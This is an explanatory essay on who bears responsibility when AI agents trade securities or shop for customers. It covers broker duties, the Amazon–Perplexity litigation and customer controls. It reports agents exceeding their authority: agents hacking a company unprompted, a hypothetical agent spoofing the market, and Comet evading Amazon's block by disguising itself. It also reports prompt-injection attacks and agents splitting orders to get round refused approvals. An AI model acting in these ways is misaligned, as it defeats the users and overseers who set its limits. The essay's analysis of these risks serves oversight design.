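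The retiree's agent would fail those conditions because it chose the options itself. But the staff's statement covers only crypto, and a developer that fails its conditions isn't automatically a broker. If the developer is neither a broker nor an adviser, the retiree's claim against it depends on their contract and ordinary law, much as it would for a shopping agent.

Senator Mark Warner wants a more direct solution. In a June letter to the Treasury, he argued that AI agents in finance should owe a duty of loyalty to the people they act for (Office of Sen. Mark Warner, *Ahead of Hearing with Secretary Bessent, Warner Encourages Treasury to Better Understand*, 2026). Software can't pay damages, so this duty would help the retiree only if the law placed it on a company.

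### What must a broker supervise if the customer brings the agent?

Robinhood says on its product page that it "does not control, supervise, monitor, recommend, or audit" outside agents. The customer assumes all risk for the agent's orders and must watch the account. LexBlog's lawyers think this language may also make the customer liable for the AI's legal violations.

Such terms can't cancel a broker's legal duties, because the Securities Exchange Act voids any agreement to waive compliance with it. But they can help show that a duty never arose. If Robinhood really doesn't recommend an outside agent's trades, Regulation Best Interest doesn't apply to them.

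Robinhood still has to supervise some of what happens when a customer's agent trades. FINRA, the US brokerage industry's self-regulator, requires each firm under its Rule 3110 to have a reasonably designed supervisory system that fits its business, as FINRA's *GenAI* notes. The rule focuses on the firm's own people and activities, and Robinhood didn't hire the customer's agent, so it probably doesn't have to supervise how the agent picks stocks. But Robinhood chose to let agents place orders, so it has to supervise the accounts and orders involved and watch for signs of manipulation.

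The retiree may also have a complaint unrelated to AI. FINRA's rules require a broker to look into a customer's finances, experience and aims before letting them trade options, even if the broker never recommends a trade. If the broker approved the retiree for risky options without checking these, it broke the rules before the agent bought anything. The complaint would be much weaker if the retiree had exaggerated their experience on the application form.

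### Thirteen questions to the SEC

Representatives Bill Foster and Brad Sherman led a letter to the SEC on 23 June 2026 that challenged disclaimers like Robinhood's (Office of Rep. Bill Foster, *Foster, Sherman Seek Regulatory Clarity on Agentic AI Trading*, 2026). In the letter, which Foster's office posted, the lawmakers argued that customers of a registered broker reasonably expect certain protections, and that calling the agent a third party's tool makes it unclear whether those protections still apply.

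They also worried that a model might favour certain companies because of biased or conflicted training data. They urged the SEC to revisit the issues in its 2023 proposal on conflicts of interest in technology that brokers and advisers use to influence investors. The SEC had withdrawn that proposal in 2025.

The letter asked 13 questions and requested answers by 31 July.

| Questions | What the lawmakers asked | What is publicly known |
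|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | Did the SEC consult brokers and AI firms about agentic trading, or formally approve it? | No answer |
| 3 and 5 | Which safeguards does it require or recommend, such as funding limits, trade approvals and logs? | General rules require checks on orders, but not a customer's approval of each agent trade |
| 4, 7 and 8 | What do developers owe, when must they register, and must agents act in the user's best interest? | Only the general definitions of broker and adviser |
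| 6 | Does a customer's use of an outside agent reduce the broker's duties? | Duties over accounts and orders remain; the best-interest duty depends on a recommendation |
| 9, 11 and 12 | Has the SEC studied whether models can obey securities law, whether agents could herd, and whether false information could mislead them? | No published assessment |
| 10 | Which rules cover developers' use or sale of customers' data? | Robinhood says the AI provider's terms apply once the data leaves its systems |
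| 13 | Does the SEC have enough authority, or must Congress act? | No answer |

The SEC doesn't appear to have replied publicly. *Why Is the SEC So Silent About Agentic Trading?* (elmerdata.ai, 2026), a post on a personal blog, found no response by 13 August. Its explanation is sensible: the signers belong to the minority party, their letter isn't a subpoena, and agencies often answer such letters late, privately or not at all.

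In May, before Robinhood launched its service, SEC Chairman Atkins had already stated the general principle that firms "remain responsible for the outcomes of the tools that they deploy" (*Remarks by Chairman Atkins on AI Innovation, Capital Markets, and Regulatory Flexibility*, 2026). He added that the SEC would not dictate which models firms use. The principle works well when a broker builds the agent, but, as the blog points out, it doesn't settle who "deployed" an agent when a developer supplies the model, a broker provides the account and the customer connects them.

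The SEC also scheduled a roundtable for 9 November on "super intelligence", President Trump's new name for AI. According to *SEC And AI* (Alois, 2026), the roundtable would cover how market participants use AI, its risks and costs, and how the SEC could support its use.

The CFTC, which regulates US futures and other derivatives, has discussed agents more directly. At a forum on 28 October, its chairman, Michael Selig, gave the example of a household appliance that earns cryptocurrency and spends it on groceries. He asked whether the developer should register, who is responsible for the agent's actions and how regulators could identify the customer behind its trades, according to EconoTimes' *CFTC Chair Selig Raises Accountability Questions for Crypto-Trading Agents* (2026). WatersTechnology's *AI governance rules coming soon, says CFTC chair* reported that Selig has also indicated that the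 agency may write new rules for AI in trading and financial advice.

### Does the disclaimer fit an agent inside the broker's app?

Robinhood's disclaimer fits an outside agent much better than one inside its own app. On the same page as the disclaimer, Robinhood also invites customers to choose a model and get an agent running "all in Robinhood". That agent comes ready to scan the market, review the customer's portfolio and trade, but the page's small print describes a product that connects customers to "a third-party AI agent".

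Robinhood might mean the disclaimer to cover only outside agents, or it might consider an in-app agent to be a third party's because another company made the model. The second reading would be hard to defend because Robinhood controls much of what the agent can do. It decides which models to offer, provides the agent's tools and turns trade approvals on by default. It also "deploys" the agent, to use Atkins's word in its ordinary sense.

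Its best argument is that the customer still makes the investment decisions. This is convincing if the customer tells the agent to buy $100 of a named stock whenever the price falls 2%. It is much less convincing in the case of the retiree, who asked for a steady income and whose agent bought options on a drug company.

A duty could then arise whether or not the customer has to approve trades. When approval is required, the agent proposes a trade to suit the customer and asks them to confirm it, which resembles a recommendation. An agent that can trade without approval has discretion over the account, which resembles an adviser's job.

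| Who chose the options | What the retiree can rely on |
|---|---|
| A human broker recommended them | Regulation Best Interest |
| A registered adviser managed the account | The adviser's fiduciary duties |
| An agent in the broker's app proposed them, and the retiree confirmed | Arguably Regulation Best Interest; undecided |
| An agent in the broker's app bought them without asking | Arguably an adviser's duties; undecided |
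| The retiree's own agent bought them | The broker's duties over the account and the order; the developer's duties are undecided |

Regulation Best Interest doesn't give customers a right to sue, so the retiree would usually take the broker to arbitration and cite the breach there.

Brokers have a practical reason to insist that the decisions belong to the customer, because if they accepted responsibility for an in-app agent's choices, they might be unable to justify them to a regulator. A broker that recommends a stock must be able to show why it suited the customer better than the alternatives. Debevoise warns that many AI models can't identify which information led to their choice, and that firms can't defend themselves by blaming the AI.

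A firm that supplies an algorithm must also describe it honestly. The SEC charged the investment firm BlueCrest with failing to tell clients that an algorithm was managing much of their money and doing worse than the firm's human traders. A broker that knew its customers' in-app agents usually underperformed an index fund would be taking a risk if it advertised them as a way to trade like an institution.

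### Checks that apply to every automated order

The SEC's market access rule, adopted in 2010, applies whether a person, a simple script or an AI agent decided on the order. A broker-dealer that gives customers access to an exchange must block orders that exceed preset credit or capital limits, and orders that look like errors because of their price, size or repetition. The broker-dealer's chief executive must certify the controls every year. Many retail brokers pass their orders to larger trading firms, and the duty then falls on the firm that takes the order to the exchange.

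The broker must control these checks itself. Limits on the customer's own computer, like those in Webull's downloadable software, can't satisfy the rule.

Knight Capital, then one of the largest traders of US stocks, lost more than $460 million in 2012 because its checks failed. According to the SEC's 2013 order against the firm, Knight had software that split customers' orders into smaller ones. Shortly before 1 August, a technician installed new code on seven of the eight servers that ran it but missed the eighth. The new code reused a switch that had once turned on an old function, which was still on the eighth server.

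When the market opened, orders with the switch turned on reached the eighth server and started the old function. The function kept sending small orders after the customer's order was complete, because years earlier Knight had moved the code that counted completed trades. In 45 minutes, Knight's system turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million orders, traded 397 million shares, and lost about $10 million a minute.

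Knight had several chances to prevent or limit the loss. Its systems sent staff 97 emails about an error before the market opened, but nobody acted on them. While trying to fix the problem, staff removed the new code from the seven servers that were working properly, and those servers then developed the same fault. The account where the unwanted shares piled up had a $2 million limit, but Knight hadn't connected it to any system that could stop orders.

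Nobody at Knight wanted these trades, but the firm still had to bear the loss. The exchanges cancelled trades in only a few stocks, and the SEC fined Knight $12 million in the agency's first case under the market access rule.

A retail agent stuck in a loop could make the same kind of mistake on a much smaller scale. A limit on order size would miss it, as it would have at Knight, where each order was small. A check for repeated orders or a limit on the total position could catch it. Neither would have helped the retiree, because a single affordable options order would pass both checks, and neither compares the order with what the customer asked for. The market access rule protects the market and the broker from runaway orders, but it doesn't protect customers from bad investments.

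### Europe, Britain and Australia

Article 17 of MiFID II, the EU's main law on investment services, sets much the same requirements. Investment firms that trade by algorithm need resilient systems, trading limits and controls against erroneous orders. They must also keep records and tell regulators that they use algorithms. More detailed rules require testing and a kill function that can cancel all of a firm's open orders at once. By contrast, the off switch in Robinhood's employee test only stopped new orders.

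Article 17 wouldn't apply to the retiree, who isn't an investment firm, and it probably wouldn't apply to a company that merely sold them a chatbot. It could well apply to a broker that supplied the agent, since the agent's orders would probably count as algorithmic trading under EU law. Article 17 also requires firms to vet clients they give direct electronic access to a market, but those clients are usually professional traders, not customers of an ordinary investing app.

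EU brokers must ask about a customer's knowledge and experience before selling them complex products such as options, even when they give no advice. If the product seems inappropriate for the customer, the broker must warn them, but they can usually go ahead anyway. If the warning goes to an agent through a software connection, the customer may never see it.

In a 2024 statement on AI in retail investing, ESMA said a firm's management remains responsible for the firm's decisions whether people or AI tools make them. Like Atkins's principle, this works better for a broker's own agent than for one the customer connects.

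Britain kept most of the EU's rules on algorithmic trading after leaving, and in 2025 the FCA said it didn't plan separate rules for AI. It relies on general duties, including the Consumer Duty, which requires firms to avoid causing foreseeable harm to retail customers. That duty might reach further than the American rules. If a British broker knew that outside agents often bought unsuitable options, it could have trouble arguing that the harm was unforeseeable, even if it had recommended nothing.

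Australia's regulator, ASIC, puts responsibility for automated advice on the company that holds the financial services licence. In its guidance on digital advice, ASIC expects that company to have at least one person who understands the algorithm. This standard is demanding for language models because even their developers often can't explain a particular answer. In 2024 ASIC reviewed 624 uses of AI at 23 licensed firms and warned that some were adopting AI faster than they were updating their controls. ASIC's rules give an Australian customer a company to hold responsible if a licensed firm supplied the agent, but they are less useful if the agent comes from an overseas developer without a licence.

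### FINRA's warnings about AI agents

FINRA's 2026 oversight report included a section on AI agents for the first time. FINRA warned that agents may act without a person's approval, exceed the authority their user meant to give, and take so many steps that nobody can trace how they reached a result. A general-purpose agent may also lack the specialist knowledge a financial task requires. FINRA suggested that firms consider tracking agents' actions, limiting what they can do and deciding where a person should step in.

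*Emerging Trend in GenAI*, a post by FINRA executive Ruppert, lists trade execution agents among six types of agent that brokers are beginning to explore. Ruppert stresses that the post creates no new requirements.

FINRA's 2027 oversight report, published on 7 December 2026, suggests stricter safeguards. These include detailed logs, clear authority to shut agents down, and keeping agents out of trading, payment and account-modification systems altogether. A quarter of FINRA's member firms have reported using generative AI, twice the share of a year earlier (Almazora, 2026, *FINRA oversight report puts AI agents, private credit under scrutiny*).

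Robinhood and its competitors promote access to trading systems as the main attraction of their agent services. This doesn't formally contradict FINRA's suggestions, which are optional and seem to concern the agents that brokers use in their own work. But an agent doesn't become more reliable when a customer connects it. The main difference is who loses money when it makes a mistake. A broker that follows FINRA's advice could bar its own carefully tested agents from a trading system that customers' untested agents can use.

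### What if nobody meant to manipulate the market?

An agent can also harm other investors, and whether that is illegal often depends on what somebody intended. Suppose an agent wants to sell 500 shares of a rarely traded stock priced at $2.00. It places orders to buy 5,000 shares at $1.98, other traders see the apparent demand, and the price rises to $2.10. The agent sells its shares for $50 more in total and cancels the buy orders. This is called spoofing, and it is illegal if the trader already planned to cancel the orders when placing them.

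The US ban on spoofing in futures markets defines the offence as placing an order with the intent to cancel it. Traders constantly cancel orders for honest reasons, so intent often distinguishes spoofing from a change of mind. Most American rules on fraud and manipulation, including those for stocks, also require scienter, a guilty state of mind such as an intention to deceive or, in many cases, recklessness.

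With older algorithms, prosecutors could infer intent from the design. Michael Coscia, a futures trader, was convicted of spoofing in 2015 after his programmer testified that Coscia had wanted software that would act like a decoy. Convicting someone who only wrote the software is harder. Jitesh Thakkar built a trading program for Navinder Sarao, whose spoofing US authorities linked to the 2010 flash crash. Prosecutors charged Thakkar too, but the judge acquitted him of conspiracy and the jury couldn't agree on the other charges. Prosecutors dropped the case in 2019.

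The agent in the example may have had no such designer. The customer asked it to get the best price, the developer trained it to be helpful, and the broker passed on orders that each looked normal. If the customer had asked for fake orders, the case would be easy. If the customer saw the pattern in the account's history and let it continue, a court might call that reckless. But if the customer never looked, it is hard to find anyone with the required state of mind. The CFTC has consistently held firms responsible for their algorithms, but LexBlog's lawyers think it is unclear whether those cases extend to a system that follows its own logic. A CFTC staff letter of December 2024 confirmed that existing rules apply to AI but didn't address intent.

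Hall, a lawyer at Davis Polk, wrote *Hugging Face Attack Is A Warning To The Securities Markets* in response to OpenAI's agents hacking another company without human instruction. Hall asks whether anything could substitute for scienter (a guilty state of mind) when no person is behind a financial crime.

One proposal is to treat the agent's acts as those of the person or firm that uses it. US commodities law already makes employers liable for what their employees do at work, including spoofing. An employee can have guilty intent, which the law then attributes to the employer. To apply the same rule to an agent, a court would have to decide either that software can have intent or that no intent is needed.

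Another option is to punish carelessness. A firm could be liable if it failed to test its agent for manipulative behaviour or ignored warnings, whatever it intended. The lawyer Yavar Bathaee proposed a version of this in 2018, in which courts would relax the usual tests of intent when people leave an opaque AI system unsupervised. This suits brokers and trading firms, which have the staff and data to spot spoofing, but it suits the retiree poorly, since he or she may not know what spoofing is.

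The EU's Market Abuse Regulation goes further by defining much manipulation by its effects. Orders that give false or misleading signals about a stock's supply, demand or price can break it even if nobody meant to deceive, although criminal penalties generally require intent. Regulators therefore don't have to work out what a language model was "trying" to do. But a customer could be fined for an agent's trick that they neither requested nor understood. A fairer rule would make that customer give up the $50 profit and reserve fines for people or companies that could have prevented the spoofing.

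## Can a shop refuse a customer's agent?

A shop can ban a customer's agent in its terms of use and try to block it, but it may have trouble enforcing the ban in court. In August 2026 a US appeals court ruled that computer-hacking laws probably don't apply to the maker of an agent that works through the customer's own browser.

Suppose a customer gives an agent their Amazon password and asks it to reorder dishwasher tablets for up to $20. The customer has authorised the purchase, but Amazon sets the conditions for using its website and may not want the agent there.

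### Amazon's lawsuit against Perplexity

Perplexity, an AI company, makes Comet, a web browser with a built-in agent called the Assistant. Its dispute with Amazon predates Comet. In *Demand to Cease and Desist*, a letter written for Amazon, Kaba (2025) complained that in November 2024 Perplexity was placing customers' orders through a few Amazon accounts that it managed. Customers could have had trouble returning products bought that way. According to the letter, Perplexity agreed to stop and to keep its agents out of Amazon's shop until the two companies reached a deal.

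In August 2025 Amazon found Perplexity's Comet agent working inside customers' accounts while identifying itself as Google's Chrome browser. According to the complaint described in PPC Land's *Amazon sues Perplexity over covert AI agent access to marketplace*, Amazon set up a barrier on 19 August, and Perplexity released a version that got past it within 24 hours. Amazon sued in November.

Amazon relied on the federal Computer Fraud and Abuse Act and a similar California law. To win under the federal act, it had to show that Perplexity intentionally accessed its computers without authorisation, obtained information, and caused at least $5,000 in losses within a year. Amazon's main precedent was *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), in which the court held a company liable because it kept entering Facebook accounts, with the users' permission, after Facebook had blocked it and told it to stop.

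Judge Maxine Chesney found the question close, but on 9 March 2026 she ordered Perplexity to keep its Comet agent out of Amazon while the case continued. FindLaw explains that she reasoned Comet had users' permission to enter their accounts but lacked Amazon's permission. The appeals court paused the order about a week later, before it took effect, according to Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026).

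### Who is visiting the shop?

On 4 August the appeals court, the Ninth Circuit, cancelled Chesney's order. Its decision depended on how Comet works:

1. The browser on the customer's computer requests a page from Amazon and displays it.
2. The Assistant takes a screenshot and sends it to Perplexity's servers.
3. The servers send back an instruction, such as to click a button.
4. The Assistant follows the instruction in the browser, which contacts Amazon again.

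Perplexity's servers never contact Amazon's directly. Rijo (2026), in *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent*, says the clearest account of this came from a brief by the digital rights group Electronic Frontier Foundation and others who supported Perplexity.

The court took "access" to mean entering a computer system, and held that only a person can do that under the act. However advanced the Assistant is, it is "a tool, not a person", so it was the customer who entered Amazon's computers. The California claim failed for the same reason. The federal act is also a criminal law, and courts interpret unclear criminal laws in the defendant's favour. SCC Online's *AI assistant or user?* (2026) explains that the judges worried Amazon's interpretation could have made ordinary customers criminally liable for helping Perplexity get in.

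Amazon's best reply was that Perplexity's servers play an active part. A customer who types "reorder the tablets" doesn't choose any of the clicks. If the customer let a stranger operate their laptop remotely, many people would say the stranger had used the customer's Amazon account. The court answered that receiving screenshots and sending instructions does not by itself count as entering Amazon's computers.

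That answer makes the agent's design important. Wilson Sonsini's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026) advises developers to avoid connecting their own computers directly to the sites their agents visit. An agent that runs its browser on the developer's servers may therefore have less protection than Comet, even if the customer gives the same instruction and Amazon receives the same order.

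In *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, McCarthy (2026) welcomed the ruling but stressed that it was narrow. The judges wrote that they were not creating "a new legal regime governing agentic AI". They decided only whether Amazon was likely to win on its hacking claims and sent the rest of the case back to the lower court.

### What a ban in the terms of use can do

Amazon asked the Ninth Circuit to reconsider, arguing that website owners are best placed to guard against dangerous agents. The court refused on 10 September, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). On 21 September Amazon filed an amended complaint that relies more on contract law and accuses Perplexity of misleading the appeals court, according to Constantin's *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (2026). Amazon says the behavior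 of Perplexity's own servers contradicted something the company had told the judges. Evidence that those servers did contact Amazon's would undermine the main reason for the August ruling. For now, the hacking laws don't prevent Perplexity from operating on Amazon's site.

The Ninth Circuit noted that Amazon could still regulate access through its terms of service for users. But customers accepted those terms, so the customer who ordered the tablets is most obviously the one who broke them. Amazon could close that customer's account or sue, but in a lawsuit it would struggle to show that it lost much by selling a box of tablets at the normal price. If Amazon accepts the order and ships it, the sale is probably valid despite the ban.

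To hold Perplexity liable, Amazon would have to show that Perplexity accepted the terms itself or wrongly caused customers to break them. Wilson Sonsini also mentions claims for getting around technical barriers and for "trespass to chattels", or interfering with someone else's property, such as a server. In *Intel v. Hamidi* (2003), California's Supreme Court required actual harm to the property or its use, so a trespass claim would be hard to win against an agent that opens about as many pages as a person does.

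In comments on McCarthy's post, the law professor Eric Goldman says that if courts enforce every ban on agents, people could accidentally break contracts by not checking each site's rules. But he adds that Amazon had stated its wishes very clearly, and that website owners sometimes need legal help to keep out attackers.

### The block on Meta's Muse

Amazon started blocking Muse, Meta's shopping agent, on the evening of 20 September. It had asked Meta to remove Amazon from the service, and Meta had declined. Customers who sent Muse to Amazon saw a popup that said an "unauthorized AI agent" was breaking conditions they had agreed to.

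Amazon could block shopping agents without a court's help. The August ruling limited Amazon's use of hacking laws against Perplexity, but it didn't require Amazon to serve agents. A block may not last, though, because a developer can respond by making its agent harder to recognise, as Amazon says Perplexity did.

### How a shop recognises an agent

| Method | What it proves | What it leaves open |
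|---|---|---|
| The agent declares its name | Nothing by itself, because any program can send any name | Whether the name is true |
| The agent signs its requests | That someone with a particular company's key sent them | Whether the customer authorised the order |
| The shop studies the visitor's behaviour | Nothing for certain; it gives a probability | Whether the visitor is an agent or an unusual person |

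With each request, a browser sends a short text called a user-agent string, which normally names the browser. An agent can add its own name, but Perplexity chose not to do this for Comet. Perplexity had an obvious reason, since Amazon had said that such a declaration would let Amazon block the Assistant. Asking agents to identify themselves works much better if the shop lets in at least some of those that do.

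Signatures are stronger. In Web Bot Auth, a method for signing automated web requests, the agent uses its developer's private key to sign details of each request, such as the site's address and the time. The shop checks the signature much as it would check a signed mandate. A valid signature doesn't show that the agent understood its instructions or that nobody has manipulated it. A separate signed mandate could show what the customer had allowed.

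An agent built to avoid detection won't sign anything, so the shop has to look for clues such as very fast clicks or unusual mouse movements. These checks can easily block real customers. Suppose 10,000 of a shop's million visits are by agents, and its test catches 95% of agents but wrongly flags 1% of people. The test will flag 9,500 agents and 9,900 people. Comet is especially hard to recognise because it works through the customer's own browser, account and internet connection.

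### Security, bad purchases and advertising

Amazon's security concerns are reasonable. Its 2025 letter cited reports that attackers could use prompt injection to steal data through Comet, and that Comet had asked a user for bank login details after following a phishing email. Such attacks could harm Amazon's customers even if Amazon's own systems worked perfectly. Still, the Ninth Circuit found that Amazon had offered only limited evidence of this risk.

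Amazon says Muse doesn't identify itself and appears to capture and store customers' login details. Meta says Muse "has no visibility into people's passwords or payment methods", because the details go into secure storage and the agent can use them without seeing them. Both statements could be true. If the AI model never sees a password, a prompt injection can't easily make it reveal one, but a thief could still try to break into the storage.

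Amazon also argues that agents shop badly. In its letter, it complained that Comet might miss the best price or delivery method and didn't offer to add products to an existing delivery. Experiments support the general worry, since agents often favour whatever is at the top of a page. But the customer bears the loss from a poor choice and can stop using the agent. The Ninth Circuit expected customers to blame the Assistant, which they had chosen to use. Amazon has a stronger interest in avoiding wrong orders that lead to returns and disputes.

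Amazon has compared agents to food delivery apps, which it says should respect a restaurant's decision not to take part. Perplexity compares Comet to Apple's Safari browser filling in an address at checkout. Amazon's comparison fits Perplexity's 2024 service well, because Perplexity was buying through its own accounts. Comet is more like Safari because it uses the customer's account, but Safari doesn't choose the product. The court didn't decide which comparison was better.

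Perplexity called Amazon's legal threat "bullying" and a danger to users' freedom to choose their own assistants (Insurance Journal, *Amazon Sues Perplexity Over 'Agentic' Shopping Tool*, 2025). It told the Ninth Circuit that Amazon wants to protect its own AI tools and show shoppers more advertising (Atkins, *Amazon's Bot Ban Aims To Stifle AI Rivals, 9th Circ. Told*, 2026). Amazon disputes this, but it has an incentive to do both. It sells advertising in its shop, and agents in the mock-shop experiments tended to avoid products labelled "Sponsored". It also has its own shopping assistant to promote.

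The security concerns may be valid even if Amazon also has a commercial motive, but that motive makes it more important to see whether Amazon would accept an agent that addressed them. *Amazon opens its seller tools to outside AI agents* (Bishop, 2026) reported that Amazon let sellers use Anthropic's Claude to run their Amazon businesses two or three days after blocking Muse. Amazon therefore accepts some outside agents where they help it sell. But TechSpot's *Amazon is blocking Meta's shopping AI agent* (2026) reported that Amazon also planned to block Google's and OpenAI's shopping agents, which suggests that it objects to more than how Muse was built.

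Amazon may change its policy on outside shopping agents. Its chief executive, Andy Jassy, said on 17 November that the company hadn't completely ruled out allowing them, provided they gave customers a good experience, according to IT之家's *亚马逊不排除放行外部AI购物智能体，前提是带来优质用户体验* (2026).

### Why Walmart lets agents in

Sunil (2026) reported in October, in *Walmart lets AI agents shop for customers*, that Walmart admits agents, with purchase approvals and privacy safeguards. A shop can therefore accept an agent without accepting every purchase it might make unattended. If a shop requires approval for each order, a customer's standing authorisation isn't enough there, even if the customer's bank and agent would both accept it.

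Amazon probably has more to lose than Walmart if agents compare prices across shops, because many online shoppers already start at Amazon. Walmart can gain orders that would otherwise go to Amazon by default. If an agent can't buy the tablets at Amazon, it can get them from Walmart, and enough lost orders might persuade Amazon to let agents in. Amazon faces less of this pressure from customers who have paid for Amazon Prime, because they would lose its free delivery by shopping elsewhere.

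### Could competition law force a shop to admit agents?

In the US, a business can usually choose whom it deals with. Refusing to deal with a rival can be illegal if it helps a company gain or keep a monopoly, but the Supreme Court said in *Verizon v. Trinko* (2004) that courts should be very cautious about forcing companies to deal with competitors. To win such a case against Amazon for refusing its agent, a developer would have to show much more than that Amazon is large and has its own agent.

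EU law may help developers more. Google refused to let a car-charging app work with Android Auto, its system for car displays. In February 2025 the EU's Court of Justice held that such a refusal can be an abuse of a dominant position if the company built the platform for others' apps as well as its own. The company can still refuse if the app would endanger the platform's security. Amazon opened its marketplace to outside sellers, but it didn't design its checkout for outside shopping agents, so it is unclear whether the same reasoning would apply.

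The EU's Digital Markets Act has special rules for the largest platforms, including Amazon's marketplace. Amazon must let customers, or companies they authorise, obtain the data that customers generate there. An agent could use this right to find out which tablets a customer usually buys, but not to place the order.

The law is much clearer for EU banks, which must let licensed payment apps access a customer's account if the customer agrees. The apps must identify themselves to the bank. A similar rule for the largest shops would meet Amazon's demand that agents identify themselves, and would stop it from refusing agents that complied. Someone would also have to license the agents and decide who pays when one causes harm.

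Consumer law gives customers less protection against refusal. A European court could strike down a shop's ban on agents if the ban was seriously unfair to consumers, but a rule requiring agents to identify themselves would probably survive. Neither the US nor the EU gives consumers a general right to send an agent of their choice to any shop.

### When the seller controls the agent

If most large shops exclude outside agents, customers who want help will have to use each shop's own. That agent may be good at finding a product in the shop and arranging delivery, but the shop has little reason to let it mention lower prices elsewhere. If the tablets cost $18 there and $15 at another shop, the customer could pay $3 more than necessary even though the agent stayed within their $20 limit.

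The eBook experiments showed that a seller's agent can also influence people who approve every order. Someone who sees only the options the agent picked may not notice what it left out.

Amazon has started to show products from other shops through its Shop Direct programme. Thompson (2026), in *Amazon's Shop Direct Strategy Could Reshape AI Shopping*, notes that this could increase competition but also raise questions about data rights and merchants' control. Customers may see a cheaper box of tablets from another shop, but Amazon still runs the comparison service.

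An outside agent may not act in the customer's interest either. Meta earns most of its money from advertising and could have Muse favour its advertisers. A customer who suspects this can try another company's agent only if the shop lets that agent in.

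## What oversight is possible without approving every order?

Customers can control an agent fairly well without approving every order. They can cap its spending, restrict where it buys, delay large orders and switch it off. They should save their approval for orders that could cost them a lot, because people who confirm many routine requests tend to stop reading them.

### What each control catches

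Automatic limits work well for stopping orders that are too large or go to the wrong place, but they can't detect whether the customer would have wanted the order.

| Control | What it catches | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Spending limit | An order with an extra zero, or too many orders in a month | A bad purchase at a normal price |
| Loss limit | A trading strategy that keeps losing | A sudden fall that passes the limit before the agent can sell |
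| Dedicated account | Losses beyond the money in the account, if the agent can't borrow | Any mistake with the money inside it |
| List of permitted sellers or assets | Fake shops and obscure stocks | The wrong product from a permitted shop |
| Approval above a threshold | A large order that the customer can see is wrong | A series of orders just below the threshold |
| Delayed execution | An order that the customer notices in time | An order that nobody looks at |
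| Log | A pattern, such as the same order five times | The first loss, which has already happened |
| Stop button | Further orders, once someone notices a problem | Orders that have already gone through |
| Reversal afterwards | Wrong goods from a shop that accepts returns | Most stock trades |

If an agent needs approval only for orders above $100, it could still buy a $900 computer without asking by ordering ten $90 parts. A limit on order size has the same weakness. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) points out that the information needed to judge an action may lie outside that action. In this example, that information is in the other nine orders, so the approval threshold should apply to total spending for the task or the day.

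Refusing an order can cause the same problem. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners handle agents' permissions, notes that agents look for another way to do a task when someone denies a request. A shopping agent denied a $120 order might place two $60 orders instead.

Delays suit shopping better than trading. A household could have its agent hold orders over $50 until evening and then list them in one message, so the household is interrupted once instead of several times. But if an agent holds a sale of 100 shares for two hours while the price drops from $50 to $44, the delay costs the customer $600.

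Goodman (2026), in *Senator Warner Makes a First Foray into Agentic AI Regulation*, notes that logs can't yet reliably show why an agent acted. But a card statement or a broker's order history is enough to show repeated purchases, such as the same water filter bought five times.

### Returning a parcel and undoing a trade

A completed stock trade is harder to reverse than a shop purchase because the other side is usually a stranger who is entitled to keep the money. The customer can only make the opposite trade at the current price. If an agent buys $2,000 of shares in the wrong company and the shares fall 8% before the customer notices, the customer gets back $1,840 by selling them.

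Exchanges can cancel trades made at prices far from the market price, but buying the wrong company's stock at a normal price doesn't qualify. A mistaken sale can be even worse. If an agent sells shares that a US customer has held for 20 years in a taxable account, the customer may owe tax on the gain even after buying them back a minute later.

Customers may also lose some protection for goods that an agent buys for them. In Britain, Section 75 of the Consumer Credit Act generally makes the credit card company liable alongside the seller if an item costing more than £100 and up to £30,000 is faulty or misdescribed. The consumer group Which? warns in its *Response to the Financial Conduct Authority's (FCA) review* that a bank might reject such a claim because an agent stood between the customer and the shop.

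### When is approval worth its cost?

Approval is worth its cost if:

p × L × d > c

Here p is the chance that the order is wrong, L is the loss if it goes through, d is the share of wrong orders that a reviewer catches, and c is the cost of a review. Suppose 1% of orders are wrong, the reviewer catches half of them, and each review costs $0.25, or about 30 seconds of someone's time at $30 an hour. Then approval is worthwhile if:

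L > $0.25 ÷ (1% × 50%) = $50

If the reviewer is tired and catches only 10% of wrong orders, the threshold rises to $250.

The loss can be much smaller than the price. If returning a $200 jacket costs $15 in postage, then L is about $15 plus the trouble of returning it, and approval isn't worthwhile at these error rates. A $200 options trade can lose the whole $200, so the same customer should check it. With a single price threshold, the customer would therefore have to check too many jacket purchases or too few options trades.

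An order that looks doubtful is worth checking even if it is small. If the chance of error is 10% instead of 1%, the threshold for checking falls from $50 to $5. In the experiment by Shimizu and colleagues, models often detected that evidence was missing but bought anyway. A program could send the customer a question when a model detects such a gap.

The formula also treats a 1% chance of losing $100 the same as a 0.01% chance of losing $10,000. A customer who couldn't afford to lose $10,000 should check that order anyway. The hardest number to find is p, because the companies that run these services don't publish their error rates.

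### How carefully do people check?

In the largest recent test, people missed most dangerous requests. The test used Claude Code, an AI agent that writes software and can ask permission before it runs a command. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that the company hired 1,053 testers and replaced one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. Testers caught about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session but about 5% after 50 or more requests.

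With the same 1% error rate and $0.25 cost, those results give much higher thresholds than $50.

| Reviewer | Share of errors caught | Approval is worthwhile above |
|---|---|---|
| Careful reviewer in the example | 50% | $50 |
| Testers early in a session | 17% | $147 |
| All testers | 13.6% | $184 |
| Testers after 50 or more requests | 5% | $500 |

Anthropic used the study to justify replacing most permission requests with an automated check, so it had an interest in the result. The testers also worked in a test environment, where they had less to lose than on their own projects. Shoppers would probably be better at spotting a $480 price for sneakers, because they understand the request and are spending their own money.

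Anthropic's data on ordinary users offers some support for that. These users approve 97% of permission requests but reject 39% of the plans Claude presents. They may pay more attention to a plan because it is easier to judge than a line of code, but plans may also give them more to disagree with.

Even a careful reviewer can miss a harmful action if the approval screen doesn't show its consequences. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 reports the user had switched to automatic approval, and in 31, including some of the same reports, the request showed a command but not what it would do to the files. A shopping agent's request should therefore show the product, the seller, the full price and whether the customer can return it. *Let the Agent Do It?* similarly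 suggests that permission requests show whether an action can be undone.

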